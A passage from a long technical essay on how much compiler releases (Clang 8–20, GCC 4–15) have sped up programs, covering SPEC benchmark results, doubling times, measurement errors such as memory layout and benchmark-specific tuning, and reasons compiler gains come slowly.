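SPEC's programs avoid that problem, because nobody tuned them for this purpose. Academic researchers posted the results of a larger test on LLVM's Discourse forum, in *Performance Regression in LLVM*. They compiled eight of the ten integer programs in SPEC CPU 2017 with seven versions of Clang, from 8 (2019) to 20 (2025), then ran each build five times on one Intel Xeon server and took the median. The table shows each program's speed with Clang 20 divided by its speed with Clang 8. The last two rows are calculated from the researchers' figures.

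| Program | -O1 | -O2 | -O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| perlbench (Perl interpreter) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| gcc (compiler) | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| mcf (vehicle scheduling) | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| xalancbmk (XML conversion) | 2.16 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| x264 (video encoder) | 1.06 | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| deepsjeng (chess) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| leela (Go) | 2.43 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| xz (data compression) | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
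| **Geometric mean** | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| **Doubling time** | 16 years | 39 years | 39 years |

Two C++ programs produce most of the gain in the -O1 column, which would otherwise appear to confirm Proebsting's law. Both more than doubled in speed between Clang 12 and Clang 14 at -O1 and barely changed at -O2. Clang 8 could already make them fast at -O2. Compiled with Clang 8, xalancbmk took about 1,280 seconds to run at -O1 and about 600 at -O2. Compiled with Clang 20 at -O1, it takes 594. LLVM's developers had evidently enabled some existing optimization at -O1. A programmer who always compiles at -O1 did get faster programs, but the fastest code the compiler can produce hardly improved.

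At -O2, the mean gain of 11% in six years is less than half of what 4% a year would give. Nearly half of the 11% comes from x264. Without that program, the mean ratio is 1.07 and the doubling time is 63 years. Video encoding is an important use of computers, so x264 belongs in the mean, but the typical program in this set gained much less.

The gains were also uneven over time. At -O2, the gcc benchmark gained 16% between Clang 8 and Clang 10, fell back in Clang 12, recovered in Clang 14, and has gained almost nothing since. The x264 benchmark gained 21% between Clang 18 and Clang 20. The researchers had originally stopped at Clang 18, which would have given a doubling time of 47 years by the same calculation.

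#### Regressions

The researchers were worried that newer versions often produced slower code than older ones. At -O3, Clang 18 didn't give the best result for any of the eight programs. Clang 20 did better, but at that level deepsjeng still ran 4.7% slower with it than with Clang 12, and perlbench ran slower with every later version than with Clang 8.

The replies help explain how a regression can reach users. One LLVM developer wrote that volunteers do all the testing beyond a basic set of checks, that no official list of performance tests exists, and that the project won't necessarily fix a slowdown on SPEC if the fix would hurt other programs. A developer at Sony replied that the company had just set up a machine to run SPEC's programs every hour. Another participant cautioned that many of the differences were below 0.5%, small enough to come from how a program is laid out in memory.

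#### Clang as the test program

The researchers then tried Clang itself, a program that LLVM's developers care about more. They used each of the seven versions to compile Clang 12 and published times of about 470 to 480 seconds. Their description doesn't make clear whether these are the times each version took to compile Clang 12 or the times the seven resulting copies of Clang 12 took to do some fixed compiling job.

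The second reading is more likely. All seven times are within about 2% of each other, which would be surprising if each were for a different version of the compiler, because compile times tend to change more than that between versions. The researchers also repeated the test with profile-guided builds of the compiler and treated the results as evidence about the quality of the generated code.

If that reading is right, the copy built with Clang 20 ran only 1.8% faster than the copy built with Clang 8. At that rate, speed would take about 240 years to double. Profile-guided optimization made the copies 9% to 15% faster when the profile came from counters the compiler inserted into the program, a benefit that hardly grew after Clang 10. When the profile came from sampling the running program, the benefit shrank from 10% with Clang 8 to 7% with Clang 20. This method needs information that links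 machine code to lines of source code, and the researchers suspected that newer versions preserve less of it.

### GCC from 5 to 14

One test gives a much faster rate. In *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, da Silva, Leite and Pereira (2025) describe BenchGen, a tool that writes artificial programs. It starts from a short string of symbols and repeatedly replaces each symbol with a longer string, a technique biologists use to model plant growth. The final string determines the program's loops, branches and function calls. They generated one C program this way and compiled it with six GCC releases, from GCC 5 (2015) to GCC 14 (2024).

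At -O3, the program took 27% less time with GCC 14 than with GCC 5, a speedup ratio of 1.37 and a doubling time of 20 years. The reduction was 32% at -O1 and 47% at -Og, a level meant for debugging. The -Og reduction would mean a doubling time of 10 years, but as with Clang's -O1, it may reflect which optimizations GCC's developers chose to include at that level more than what the compiler could do. Even at -O0, the program took 7% less time.

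These are the best results for any release comparison at a standard optimization level, and they rest on a single artificial program. BenchGen builds it from four array operations: create, insert, remove and search. In the published example, one operation subtracts 1 from every element of an array, and another searches the array for a particular value. The same fragments appear repeatedly, so if GCC compiles one of them into faster code, the whole program speeds up. A real program contains many kinds of code, so an improvement to one loop affects a smaller share of the running time.

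The result is still evidence that GCC's output for some simple code improved a great deal in nine years. But it doesn't show how much a typical program gained, and the mean gain across eight or twelve real programs is a better guide to that.

### Giving each release its best settings

All of these tests use the same settings for every release, which may be unfair to newer ones, because developers add support for new processors and new kinds of optimization that the standard levels leave off. In *The importance of using a fresh version of GCC*, Makarov (2014) instead gave each of three releases close to the best settings it offered and tested them on an Intel Haswell processor from 2013.

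| SPEC's 2000 suite | GCC 4.2 score | GCC 4.8 score | Ratio | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, 64-bit | 3,832 | 4,228 | 1.10 | 41 years |
| Floating point, 64-bit | 5,001 | 6,040 | 1.21 | 22 years |
| Integer, 32-bit | 3,468 | 4,184 | 1.21 | 22 years |
| Floating point, 32-bit | 4,251 | 5,420 | 1.27 | 17 years |

The doubling times here use the nearly six years between the start of the two series. The 64-bit integer result is close to the 51 years from Jones's model, so fixed settings didn't hide much progress there. The other doubling times are much shorter. GCC 4.2 had no setting for Haswell, so Makarov had to use the one for a much older Intel chip. GCC 4.2 also couldn't produce Haswell's newer SIMD instructions.

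Whether this counts as compiler progress depends on the question. Someone who uses an old compiler on a new computer does lose that speed, but part of the gain comes from instructions that hardware designers added and newer compilers started using. The same issue affects SUSE's comparison of GCC 7.5 with GCC 14.2 on a recent AMD server processor. SUSE says much of the improvement arose because GCC 7.5 didn't support the processor and used narrower SIMD instructions.

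Jambor and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing GCC 13.4 with GCC 15.2, since both support the AMD processor they used. With link-time optimization and aggressive settings, the newer release scored 5.9% higher on the ten integer programs of SPEC CPU 2017. The GCC 13 and GCC 15 series began two years apart. At that rate, scores would double in about 24 years.

Two years is a short period, however, and part of the gain came from fixing a problem in the older release. GCC 13 used the processor's widest SIMD instructions for x264's main loops, which slowed the loops down because they ran too few iterations to fill those instructions. GCC 15 switches to narrower instructions for the iterations left over at the end. Results for floating-point programs varied even more. An image-processing benchmark ran 39% faster, while a fluid simulation lost 45% of its performance because its main loop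 happened to be placed at a memory address that slowed it down.

### Longer compile times

Newer releases usually take longer to compile a program. LLVM 11 took 1.35 seconds to build Kapoulkine's library at -O2, 2.2 times as long as LLVM 2.7, which took 0.62 seconds. Da Silva and colleagues found that GCC's compile time rose by about 42% between releases 5 and 14. At these rates, compile time on identical hardware would double every 18 years for GCC and every nine years for LLVM.

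Most of LLVM's increase comes from optimization, since building the library at -O0, where the compiler does very little optimizing, took only 13% longer. GCC's compile time rose by 31% even at -O0. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the rise to new optimization passes, but the 31% figure suggests that much of GCC's rise has other causes. In *Tracking compile time and compiler sizes for LLVM and GCC*, UoB-HPC, a University of Bristol group that tracks weekly builds of both compilers, points to new C++ features and the growing number of processor types each compiler supports.

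Compile times haven't risen with every release. Makarov found that GCC 4.5 compiled programs up to 10% faster than the previous release at -O2, the first considerable improvement in compilation speed since GCC 4.2. LLVM 2.7, the starting point for Kapoulkine's test, was 15% to 50% slower than LLVM 2.5 when compiling 64-bit code, so a test that started with LLVM 2.5 might have shown a larger increase in compile time.

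For most software, the extra compile time matters little. Running all 12 of Kapoulkine's algorithms once took 130 milliseconds less with LLVM 11, so six runs make up for the longer build. Programmers notice the extra compile time more than users do, since they may compile a program many times a day and run each version only briefly.

### Doubling times

The table below converts the published results to annual rates and doubling times, with each period measured from the start of the release series. It leaves out the 12% outlier and Clang's -O1 result.

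With standard settings and real programs, the doubling times are 39 years or more, at least twice Proebsting's 18. The results closest to 18 years come from newer processor support or from the one artificial program. The integer programs in Scott's on/off test had an average doubling time of 26 years since 1955. Compilers therefore seem to have improved these kinds of programs more slowly since 2002 than over the field's whole history, although the two methods differ too much for a precise comparison.

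The doubling times are all imprecise because the underlying gains are small. If the mean gain from Clang 8 to Clang 20 were two percentage points higher or lower, the doubling time would be 34 or 47 years instead of 39.

| Comparison | Period | Programs | Speedup ratio | Annual rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.2 to 4.5, 32-bit | 2002–2010 | 12 SPEC integer programs | 1.05 | 0.6% | 113 years |
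| GCC 4.0 to 4.5, 64-bit | 2005–2010 | 12 SPEC integer programs | 1.07 | 1.4% | 51 years |
| GCC 4.2 to 4.8, 64-bit, best settings | 2007–2013 | 12 SPEC integer programs | 1.10 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| GCC 4.2 to 4.8, 64-bit, best settings | 2007–2013 | 14 SPEC floating-point programs | 1.21 | 3.3% | 22 years |
| LLVM 2.7 to 11, -O2 | 2010–2020 | 12 algorithms from one library | 1.13 | 1.2% | 60 years |
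| GCC 5 to 14, -O3 | 2015–2024 | 1 artificial program | 1.37 | 3.6% | 20 years |
| Clang 8 to 20, -O2 | 2019–2025 | 8 SPEC integer programs | 1.11 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| Clang 8 to 20, -O2, without x264 | 2019–2025 | 7 SPEC integer programs | 1.07 | 1.1% | 63 years |
| Clang 8 to 20 (likely reading) | 2019–2025 | Clang 12 itself | 1.02 | 0.3% | 240 years |
| GCC 13 to 15, aggressive settings | 2023–2025 | 10 SPEC integer programs | 1.06 | 2.9% | 24 years |

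## Errors that can hide or invent a gain of a few percent

If compilers improve by 1% to 4% a year, many other things can affect a program's running time more than the difference between two successive releases. Some of this variation is random noise, such as when the operating system runs a background task during a measurement, and averaging several runs removes most of it. Other errors are the same on every run, so averaging doesn't remove them and makes the wrong result look more precise.

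### Memory layout

The processor's caches use the memory addresses of a program's instructions and data to determine where to store copies, and its branch predictors use addresses to predict which instructions come next. Two frequently run pieces of code may need the same slot in one memory layout but not in another. A new compiler release nearly always changes the layout as a side effect. For example, if it makes one function shorter, the functions after it move.

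Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, measured how much this matters by testing whether GCC's -O3 level produces faster code than -O2. They ran 12 C programs from SPEC's 2006 suite on an Intel Core 2 processor, and nine of them on an older Pentium 4. Then they changed two things that ought to make no difference: the order in which the compiled files are joined into a program, called the link order, and the size of the Unix environment. The environment is a list of text settings that the system loads into memory before the stack, where a program keeps its local variables, so lengthening even an unused setting shifts the stack.

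Across 33 link orders, -O3 made the Perl interpreter anywhere from about 7% slower to 8% faster. Five of the 12 programs ran faster at -O3 with some link orders and slower with others. The median program's speedup varied by two percentage points on the Core 2 and by eight on the Pentium 4. Makarov's 32-bit comparison of GCC releases, which found a total gain of about 5%, also used a Pentium 4. The environment's size usually mattered less, but depending on that size, -O3 made the program lbm anywhere from 12% slower to 9% faster. Programs compiled with Intel's own compiler were just as sensitive to link order and environment size.

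To check the explanation, the researchers forced the stack to start at the same address regardless of the environment's size. The effect disappeared in every program except the Perl interpreter, which copies the environment into its own data.

These errors don't cancel out over a whole suite. Mytkowicz and colleagues found that the average speedup of all their programs varied by 7% across 66 layouts. Suppose layout had the same effect on the comparison of Clang 8 with Clang 20, which found an 11% gain at -O2 in six years. An error of 3.5% in either direction would put the doubling time anywhere from 30 to 58 years, instead of 39. In a 20-year comparison at the same rate of progress, the range would be only 36 to 43 years, because the gain would accumulate while the layout error stayed the same size.

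The remedy is to measure many layouts. The researchers combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes and ran the Perl interpreter three times in each of the 484 combinations. On average, -O3 made the interpreter 0.7% faster, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. A test with a single layout could have been off by ten times that gain.

### Does -O3 beat -O2?

*STABILIZER* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2013) describes a quicker way to sample layouts. Its tool places a program's functions, stack frames and other data at random addresses, then moves the functions and stack frames again every half second while the program runs. One run therefore averages over many layouts. The tool slows the median program by 6.7%, but it slows both versions in a comparison, so this doesn't bias the result.

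They used it to test the optimization levels of LLVM 3.1 on 18 programs from SPEC's 2006 suite, with 30 runs of each build. Going from -O1 to -O2 made a statistically significant difference to 17 programs, three of which became slower. Going from -O2 to -O3 made a significant difference to nine, three of which became slower.

The researchers then tested all 18 programs together. For -O3 against -O2, the p-value was 0.264, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time if -O3 had no overall effect. Even for -O2 against -O1, the p-value was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They concluded that the effect of -O3 is "indistinguishable from random noise."

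That wording is a little misleading, since -O3 clearly changed the speed of half the programs. The published p-values match a test that treats the 18 programs as 18 data points, so the "noise" includes differences among programs in whether -O3 helps. Reducing it much would require testing more programs, because more runs of the same ones would do little.

### Averages and optimization levels

The Clang comparison has the same weakness. Its eight programs gained between nothing and 47% at -O2. Treating them as a random sample of all programs gives a 95% confidence interval of zero to 24% for the average gain. The doubling time could be as short as 20 years, or compilers may not have improved the average program at all. The calculation is rough because eight programs are very few and x264, the video encoder, accounts for most of the spread, but it shows how little can be learned about software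 in general from a small suite. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus two percentage points would take about 160 programs with the same spread.

The choice of summary matters too. All of these figures come from the timings on LLVM Discourse:

| Summary of the change from Clang 8 to Clang 20 | Speedup ratio | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at -O1 | 1.30 | 16 years |
| Mean at -O2 | 1.11 | 39 years |
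| Mean with each program at its fastest level | 1.10 | 45 years |
| Mean at -O2, without x264 | 1.07 | 63 years |
| Median at -O2 | 1.05 | 85 years |

The -O1 figure is so high because the level changed between releases. A tester can guard against this by compiling each program at every level and keeping the fastest result for each release, as in the third row. The highest level isn't always the fastest. The vehicle-scheduling program mcf ran fastest at -O1 with both releases.

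No such correction exists for x264, whose gain is real. A tester can at best publish the median and each program's ratio along with the mean, so that readers can see when one program accounts for much of the result.

### Optimizations aimed at a benchmark

Vendors compete for high SPEC scores, so their compiler writers study the benchmark programs closely. Mashey (1995) warned in a newsgroup post, *gcc as benchmark*, that benchmarks degrade over time as compiler writers make "frenzied efforts to crack them."

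An early example was matrix300, a program in SPEC's 1989 suite that multiplied large matrices. Compilers began dividing the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the cache, which could make the program five or more times as fast. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, shows how scores on one IBM computer jumped after a change of compiler. The suite's overall score was the geometric mean of only ten programs, so making one of them five times as fast raised it by 17%. Blocking is a legitimate optimization that helps many scientific programs, but it was an error to base a tenth of the score on a program that did almost nothing but multiply matrices.

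In a later case, it was harder to tell whether the optimizations were legitimate. McCalpin (2003), in *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark*, examined published results for Sun's computers on the 14 floating-point programs of the 2000 suite. One optimization had made the program art 7.1 times as fast, and a new compiler setting had made swim 4.6 times as fast. The overall score is a geometric mean, so together they multiplied it by the fourteenth root of 7.1 × 4.6, a gain of about 28%. At Proebsting's rate of 4% a year, compilers would take more than six years to produce the same gain.

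McCalpin worked for IBM, a competitor, but he had co-written a report on time-skewing, the technique he thought Sun was using. The swim program simulates shallow water on a square grid. At each time step it reads large arrays from memory and does little arithmetic on them, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. Time-skewing reorders the work so that the processor advances part of the grid through many time steps while the data for that part is in the processor's cache.

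The answers remain correct, but swim's code spreads each step over three subroutines and treats the grid's edges separately, so the compiler needs a lot of special analysis to recognize the pattern. McCalpin expected the optimization to fail on slightly different source code, and doubted that any compiler could apply it to the irregular grids of real ocean models.

In 2024, SPEC added a note to the results for its 2017 suite that were affected by an optimization in Intel's compiler. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* quotes the note in full. According to the note, the compiler used prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data to speed up xalancbmk, the XML converter, through a transformation with "narrow applicability." SPEC left the old results in its database but said it would not publish new results that used the optimization.

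ServeTheHome counted over 2,500 affected results. It also compared a server that used the optimization with a newer one that had a faster Intel processor and a newer compiler but didn't use the optimization. The newer server won on nine of the ten integer programs and lost clearly on xalancbmk. The site estimated that the optimization had raised overall scores by less than 10%. For one program alone to raise a ten-program mean by 5%, it must run about 1.6 times as fast.

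SPEC's rules for the 2026 suite now define a "benchmark special" as an optimization tuned to a SPEC program in a way that doesn't reasonably apply to independently written software. A company can show that an optimization isn't one by using it to speed up some independent real-world code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with and without it. That threshold is low given how much layout alone can change a program's speed, and repeating runs of the same two builds would not show whether the gain came from layout.

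This kind of tuning probably affects Scott's on/off test, which relied on a manufacturer's scores, more than the comparisons of GCC and LLVM releases. Engineers on that manufacturer's C and C++ compilers admitted that customers' programs often ran slower than benchmarks had led them to expect. Rotithor, Harris and Davis list several reasons in *Measurement and Analysis of C and C++ Performance* (1998). Benchmarks were slow to include new language features, so optimizer writers gave those features less attention. Old source code forced programmers to choose settings that blocked optimizations, and some programmers who had run into compiler bugs avoided optimization entirely.

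A tester can check for this error by timing programs that have never been used as benchmarks, or by rewriting a benchmark's main loop in an equivalent form. A generally useful optimization should still speed up the rewritten loop.

### Processors and compiler settings

A compiler produces code for a particular set of processor instructions. The settings listed for the Clang comparison don't name a processor, so every version compiled for the basic 64-bit x86 instruction set. The test server's Xeon also had newer, wider SIMD instructions, but the comparison didn't measure any progress in using them. Naming the actual processor can instead favor newer releases, as in Makarov's Haswell test. Neither choice is right for every purpose, so a careful tester would build both ways and report the results separately.

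Some compilers can also split a program's loops across several processor cores. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, an analysis of published SPEC scores, found that this greatly inflated the results of certain programs. The analysis left out the six programs that benefited most, which would have raised scores on the 2006 suite by as much as 25%. Confining each program to one core avoids the problem in a test of compilers.

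Tests at the standard optimization levels can hide progress because those levels leave out link-time and profile-guided optimization. In the test that used Clang itself as the program, the likely reading of the figures is that the gain rises from 1.8% to 5.9% when each version uses whichever method of profile-guided optimization works better for it. That shortens the doubling time from about 240 years to 73.

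If the new release is tested with a profile, the old one should be too. Comparing an ordinary Clang 8 build with a profiled Clang 20 build would show a gain of 17%, most of which was already available in 2019. SPEC allowed profiles in base results for its 1995 suite but now allows them only in peak results, so a history of base scores mixes the two practices.

### Programs already tuned by hand

Hand-tuned code, like Kapoulkine's library, leaves less for a better compiler to improve. *Benchmark Results for pmatrix.module* reports timings for multiplying two 400 × 400 matrices. A plain version in C took 147 seconds, and a hand-optimized one took 32.3 seconds. A plain version in Sather, another language, took 33.8 seconds with an optimizing compiler.

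Adding the same optimizations to a C compiler would make the plain C program more than four times as fast and the tuned one hardly any faster. The measured gain would therefore depend almost entirely on which version the tester chose. A suite of carelessly written programs would overstate compiler progress for software whose authors care about speed. Testing plain and tuned versions of each program would at least show how large the difference is.

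### A protocol for a 20-year test

A sound test would need to guard against all of these errors at once:

1. Choose the programs before timing anything. Take at least 50 from many fields, including some that no benchmark suite has used and some in both plain and hand-tuned versions.
2. Use one machine, with the same operating system and libraries throughout, and confine each program to one core.
3. Test a release from every four or five years, so that the results show when the gains came.
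4. Compile everything once for an instruction set that all the releases support, and once for the closest match to the test machine that each release offers.
5. Give each release its fastest settings for each program, including link-time and profile-guided optimization. Choose the settings and collect the profiles on one set of inputs, then time the programs on another.
6. Time each build in at least 30 random layouts, in random order, and check the output every time.
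7. Publish every program's speedup ratio, the geometric mean, the median and a confidence interval calculated across programs.

Most of this requires only patience, but four of the requirements are hard to meet.

**Programs that every release accepts.** According to SPEC's FAQ, programs in its 2017 suite fail to build with GCC 10, 14 or 15 unless the tester adds settings that make the compiler more tolerant. No setting can make a 2006 compiler accept C++ features introduced in 2011, so a test that starts with a 2006 compiler would miss whatever compiler writers have done to speed up those features.

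**Random layouts.** Stabilizer runs as a pass inside LLVM, so someone would have to adapt it to every LLVM release in the test, and it can't randomize code generated by GCC. The original has long been unmaintained. Rosbach's version, *Stabilizer*, partly works with LLVM 12 but sometimes crashes when randomizing code or the stack. Shuffling link orders and environment sizes works with any compiler, but Curtsinger and Berger point out that it needs far more runs and moves whole files of code rather than individual functions.

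One run of SPEC's 2017 suite can take several hours even on a fast desktop processor, according to Chips and Cheese (2024), a site that reviews processor designs. At four hours per run, testing every combination of five compiler releases, two instruction sets and 30 layouts would take 50 days, not counting any search for the best settings. Mytkowicz and colleagues needed 12 days for their slowest program alone, even with reduced inputs. Splitting the runs across several machines of the same model would be faster, but small differences between the machines would affect the results.

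Good test programs that compiler writers haven't already studied are hard to find. A good test program is portable, runs long enough to time, and produces output that is easy to check. Compiler writers look for the same qualities when they test their own work, so many of the best candidates have already influenced the compilers. Less familiar programs would take more work to prepare, and the tester would still have to decide how many of each kind to include, because there is no agreed list of what a typical computer runs.

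## Why compiler gains come slowly

Measurement errors can hide a year's progress, but they can't make a doubling time of 18 months look like one of 40 or 60 years, so compilers really do improve slowly. Perhaps they already produce nearly the fastest code possible. Or there may still be plenty to gain, but only from optimizations that compilers can't do, or can't do without more resources than anyone will commit.

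### Early compilers already had the main optimizations

John Backus of IBM started the Fortran project in 1954, when programmers widely believed that compiled code would be intolerably slower than code they wrote by hand. His team therefore made fast code its main goal. IBM released the compiler to users of its 704 computer in April 1957.

In *A technological review of the FORTRAN I compiler* (1982), Frances Allen found that the compiler already did much of what later optimizing compilers do. It removed repeated calculations, moved constant ones out of loops, and replaced the multiplications that locate an array element with additions (strength reduction). The IBM 704 had only three index registers, which kept track of positions in arrays. To allocate them, the compiler estimated how often each part of the program would run and dealt with the busiest loops first. Allen was startled to see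 that it had turned two nested loops for copying a 10-by-10 array into a single loop of 100 steps.

Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, estimated that programs written with earlier systems often ran at a half to a tenth of the machine's real speed, while those written with newer systems, including Fortran, ran at anywhere from half speed to almost full speed. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) reports that one early user wrote a program in four hours and judged that three days of hand coding would not have made it appreciably faster. These are the developers' own accounts, but if they are roughly right, later compilers could make programs from the newer systems at most twice as fast before matching hand-written code.

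Many optimizations were already known by 1971. *A Catalogue of Optimizing Transforms* (Allen and Cocke, 1971) described all three changes from the box-volume example: moving constant calculations out of loops, keeping values in registers, and inlining. It also covered loop unrolling, merging neighboring loops, and instruction scheduling, which cut one example sequence from 23 processor cycles to 13.

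Some of these ideas took longer to reach users. Allen and Cocke wrote that no commercial compiler yet did inlining, apart from automatically expanding certain functions. They thought register allocation, the choice of which values to keep in registers, was possibly the hardest optimization. Most compilers used variants of the Fortran method until 1980, when Gregory Chaitin at IBM successfully treated register allocation as a graph-coloring problem. In the graph, each value is a point, and a line joins any two values the program needs at the same time. Each color stands for a register, and joined points must have different colors.

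Chow (1984), in *A Portable Machine-Independent Global Optimizer*, measured how much each main optimization contributed. He wrote the optimizer as a doctoral student at Stanford and tested it on 13 small programs on a DEC 10 mainframe. Inlining alone cut the average running time by 10%, the optimizer alone cut it by 35%, and both together cut it by 45%. The optimizer worked on one procedure at a time, so inlining helped by giving it longer procedures to work on.

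Chow then switched off parts of the optimizer. These are the average running times for programs that had already been through inlining:

| Optimizations applied | Running time (optimizer off = 1) |
|---|---|
| Local optimizations only | 0.95 |
| Local optimizations and register allocation | 0.79 |
| All except register allocation | 0.87 |
| All except code motion, strength reduction and removal of repeated calculations | 0.85 |
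| All except copy propagation | 0.65 |
| All | 0.61 |

Most of the gain depends on register allocation and on the optimizations that remove or move calculations. Without either, the optimizer loses more than half its benefit. Copy propagation, which replaces a copied variable with the original, makes much less difference. A compiler that already had both would gain only a few percent from each additional optimization like copy propagation.

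Chow's programs ran 1.9 times as fast (geometric mean) with inlining and the optimizer, a gain of 0.9 doublings. Scott's integer programs, on a compiler from the late 1990s, ran 3.2 times as fast with optimization, a gain of 1.7 doublings. The comparison is loose because the machines, programs and unoptimized baselines all differ, but it suggests that one student's optimizer in 1983 already provided about half as many doublings as a manufacturer's best compiler did 14 years later.

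The early start therefore explains much of why compiler gains come slowly, but not why compilers have made so little use of newer hardware. Clang 11, for example, didn't use SIMD instructions in any of Kapoulkine's four plain filters.

### A compiler can't change what the program does

A programmer can speed up a program by choosing a different method, but the code a compiler produces has to give the same results as the original program for every valid input, including inputs that nobody will ever use.

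This limits even simple changes. Allen and Cocke give the example of a division that the program reaches on only some of its paths. Moving the division to an earlier point might save time, but the program could then divide by zero in a case where the original never would. Arithmetic with fractions adds another restriction, because computers round each result and a different order of operations can change the last digits. Chow's optimizer made an integer matrix multiplication 3.1 times as fast but the same program with real numbers only 2.6 times as fast. One reason was that several of the optimizations didn't apply to real numbers. (The other was that the arithmetic itself took up more of the time.)

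The largest gains usually come from changing the algorithm. Bubble sort, which orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbors, can need about 450 million comparisons for 30,000 numbers, while merge sort needs fewer than 450,000. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Profiling to Optimization*, timed a bubble sort of that length on an Intel processor. Giving the compiler a profile of the program changed the sort's speed by less than 1%. To replace bubble sort with merge sort, a compiler would have to recognize that the loops sort a list. Merge sort also normally uses extra memory, which the programmer may not want the program to use.

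Changing how a program stores its data is nearly as hard. Algorithmica's *Matrix Multiplication*, an online tutorial, makes a matrix multiplication about 30% faster by first copying one matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so that the inner loop reads memory in order. A compiler could in principle make the same temporary copy. Storing the matrix that way throughout the program would avoid the copying, but all code that uses the matrix would have to change, including code in other files and libraries.

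A compiler must preserve a program's results, which limits how much it can speed the program up. Improvement gets harder as compilers approach that limit. The requirement hasn't become stricter since 1957, so it can't by itself explain a slowdown.

### Hard problems and a few seconds to solve them

Even among the changes it is allowed to make, a compiler can't search for the best code. Lopes and Regehr point out that many of the problems it faces, such as choosing the best machine instructions, are intractable, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Allen and Cocke thought "amelioration" was a more accurate word than "optimization".

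Lopes and Regehr illustrate the phase-ordering problem, the search for a good sequence of optimizations, with a small function of two numbers, *a* and *b*. It uses five operations to calculate −*a* and −*b*, find their difference and their sum, and combine those two results with a bit-by-bit "exclusive or".

LLVM has two rules that apply here:

- (−*a*) − (−*b*) becomes *b* − *a*
- (−*a*) + (−*b*) becomes −(*a* + *b*)

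Applying only the first rule leaves the total at five operations, because the addition still uses both −*a* and −*b*. Applying only the second raises it to six, because the subtraction still uses them and the rule adds a negation. With both rules, nothing uses −*a* or −*b*, so the compiler deletes them and four operations remain. A compiler that accepted only changes with an immediate benefit would reject both rules and miss the saving.

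LLVM's developers chose to apply such rules in the hope that a later change to the code will make them worthwhile. That works in this function, but Lopes and Regehr show a similar one that also stores −*a* and −*b* in memory. The negations then have to stay, and the rule increases the number of operations from three to four.

One suggestion is to try all the rules provisionally and keep only the combinations that reduce the total. That would solve the problem inside this one pass, but the same problem arises between passes, where there are far more possibilities. Ten passes can run in about 3.6 million different orders, even if each runs only once.

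Chow's measurements show how misleading this can be. He tried leaving out copy propagation, the code-motion group or the optimization of memory writes when compiling a quicksort and a program that finds prime numbers. Leaving out any one of these optimizations made both programs slower, so each seemed worth having, but leaving out all three made both programs faster than they were with full optimization. The quicksort's time fell from 1.30 seconds to 1.26.

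A compiler has little time to search for better code. Programmers are used to building a small library in a second or two, and they would object if the search made that take an hour.

### Only hot code matters

Most optimizations change code that hardly affects the running time. Amdahl's law gives the overall effect of speeding up one part of a program. If that part takes a fraction *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

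overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run and one loop takes 40 of them, so *p* is 0.4. An optimization that doubles the loop's speed, so that *s* is 2, saves 20 seconds and makes the program 1.25 times as fast. Doubling the loop's speed again saves only 10 seconds, which makes the program another 14% faster. A third doubling saves 5 seconds, for a gain of 8%. Even if the loop took no time, the program would still take 60 seconds, so the total speedup cannot exceed 1.67.

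Equally impressive improvements to the same loop therefore save less and less time. To keep the gains up, compiler writers have to find new ways to speed up the other 60 seconds, which may be spread over thousands of functions with little in common.

This fits the release comparisons, in which one or two programs often accounted for much of the gain. An optimization makes a large difference when it suits a program's hot code, which it doesn't for most programs.

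### Optimizations that help too few people

Some optimizations would work but aren't worth building, as Arch Robison argued in *The Impact of Economics on Compiler Optimization* (2001). The abstract, quoted in part in the blog post *Language Optimisations vs Domain-Specific Optimisations* (2005), compares optimizations to poetry: "more are written than are actually published in commercial compilers." Robison explained that many have too narrow an audience to justify their cost in a general-purpose compiler, and that a custom compiler for that audience would be too expensive.

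Suppose an optimization makes one program in 200 run 20% faster and does nothing for the rest. It may be valuable to that program's users, but the average program gains less than 0.1%, far too little to show up in a benchmark suite. Meanwhile, the optimization may slow compilation and introduce bugs for every user of the compiler. LLVM's collection of small rewriting rules had grown to 30,000 lines of C++ by 2018, and Lopes and Regehr mention a testing project that found more bugs there than in any other LLVM file.

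Compiler developers also have other work, such as fixing bugs, supporting new languages and processors, and responding to Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in processors. Old design decisions are also hard to revisit. Lopes and Regehr trace many of LLVM's design decisions to guesses that Chris Lattner, who started the project, made around 2007.

The history of benchmark tuning supports Robison. Sun could expect a higher SPEC score to help sell computers, so its compiler writers had good reason to speed up swim, a shallow-water benchmark. Users of real ocean models had no comparable way to get a compiler team's attention.

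Lopes and Regehr acknowledge that open-source compilers have weakened this obstacle, because anyone who needs an unusual optimization can now add it. But someone still has to write the optimization, persuade the project to accept it, and keep it working as the rest of the compiler changes.

### Headroom in the compiler's own settings

The easiest remaining speed gain to measure is what a compiler could get from better use of its existing optimizations. In *Grouptuner*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched for the best combination of 206 GCC 9.2 options for each of 36 programs. Their tool starts from -O3, changes a group of related options, compiles and times the program, and builds on the fastest combinations. After 500 trials per program, the average improvement over -O3 was 12.4%, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for five other search methods.

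That is about as much as Clang gained at -O2 in six years, so the compiler's fixed choices do make programs somewhat slower than they could be. But finding better choices is slow. For mcf, a program that runs for about 11 seconds, the search took 7.6 hours.

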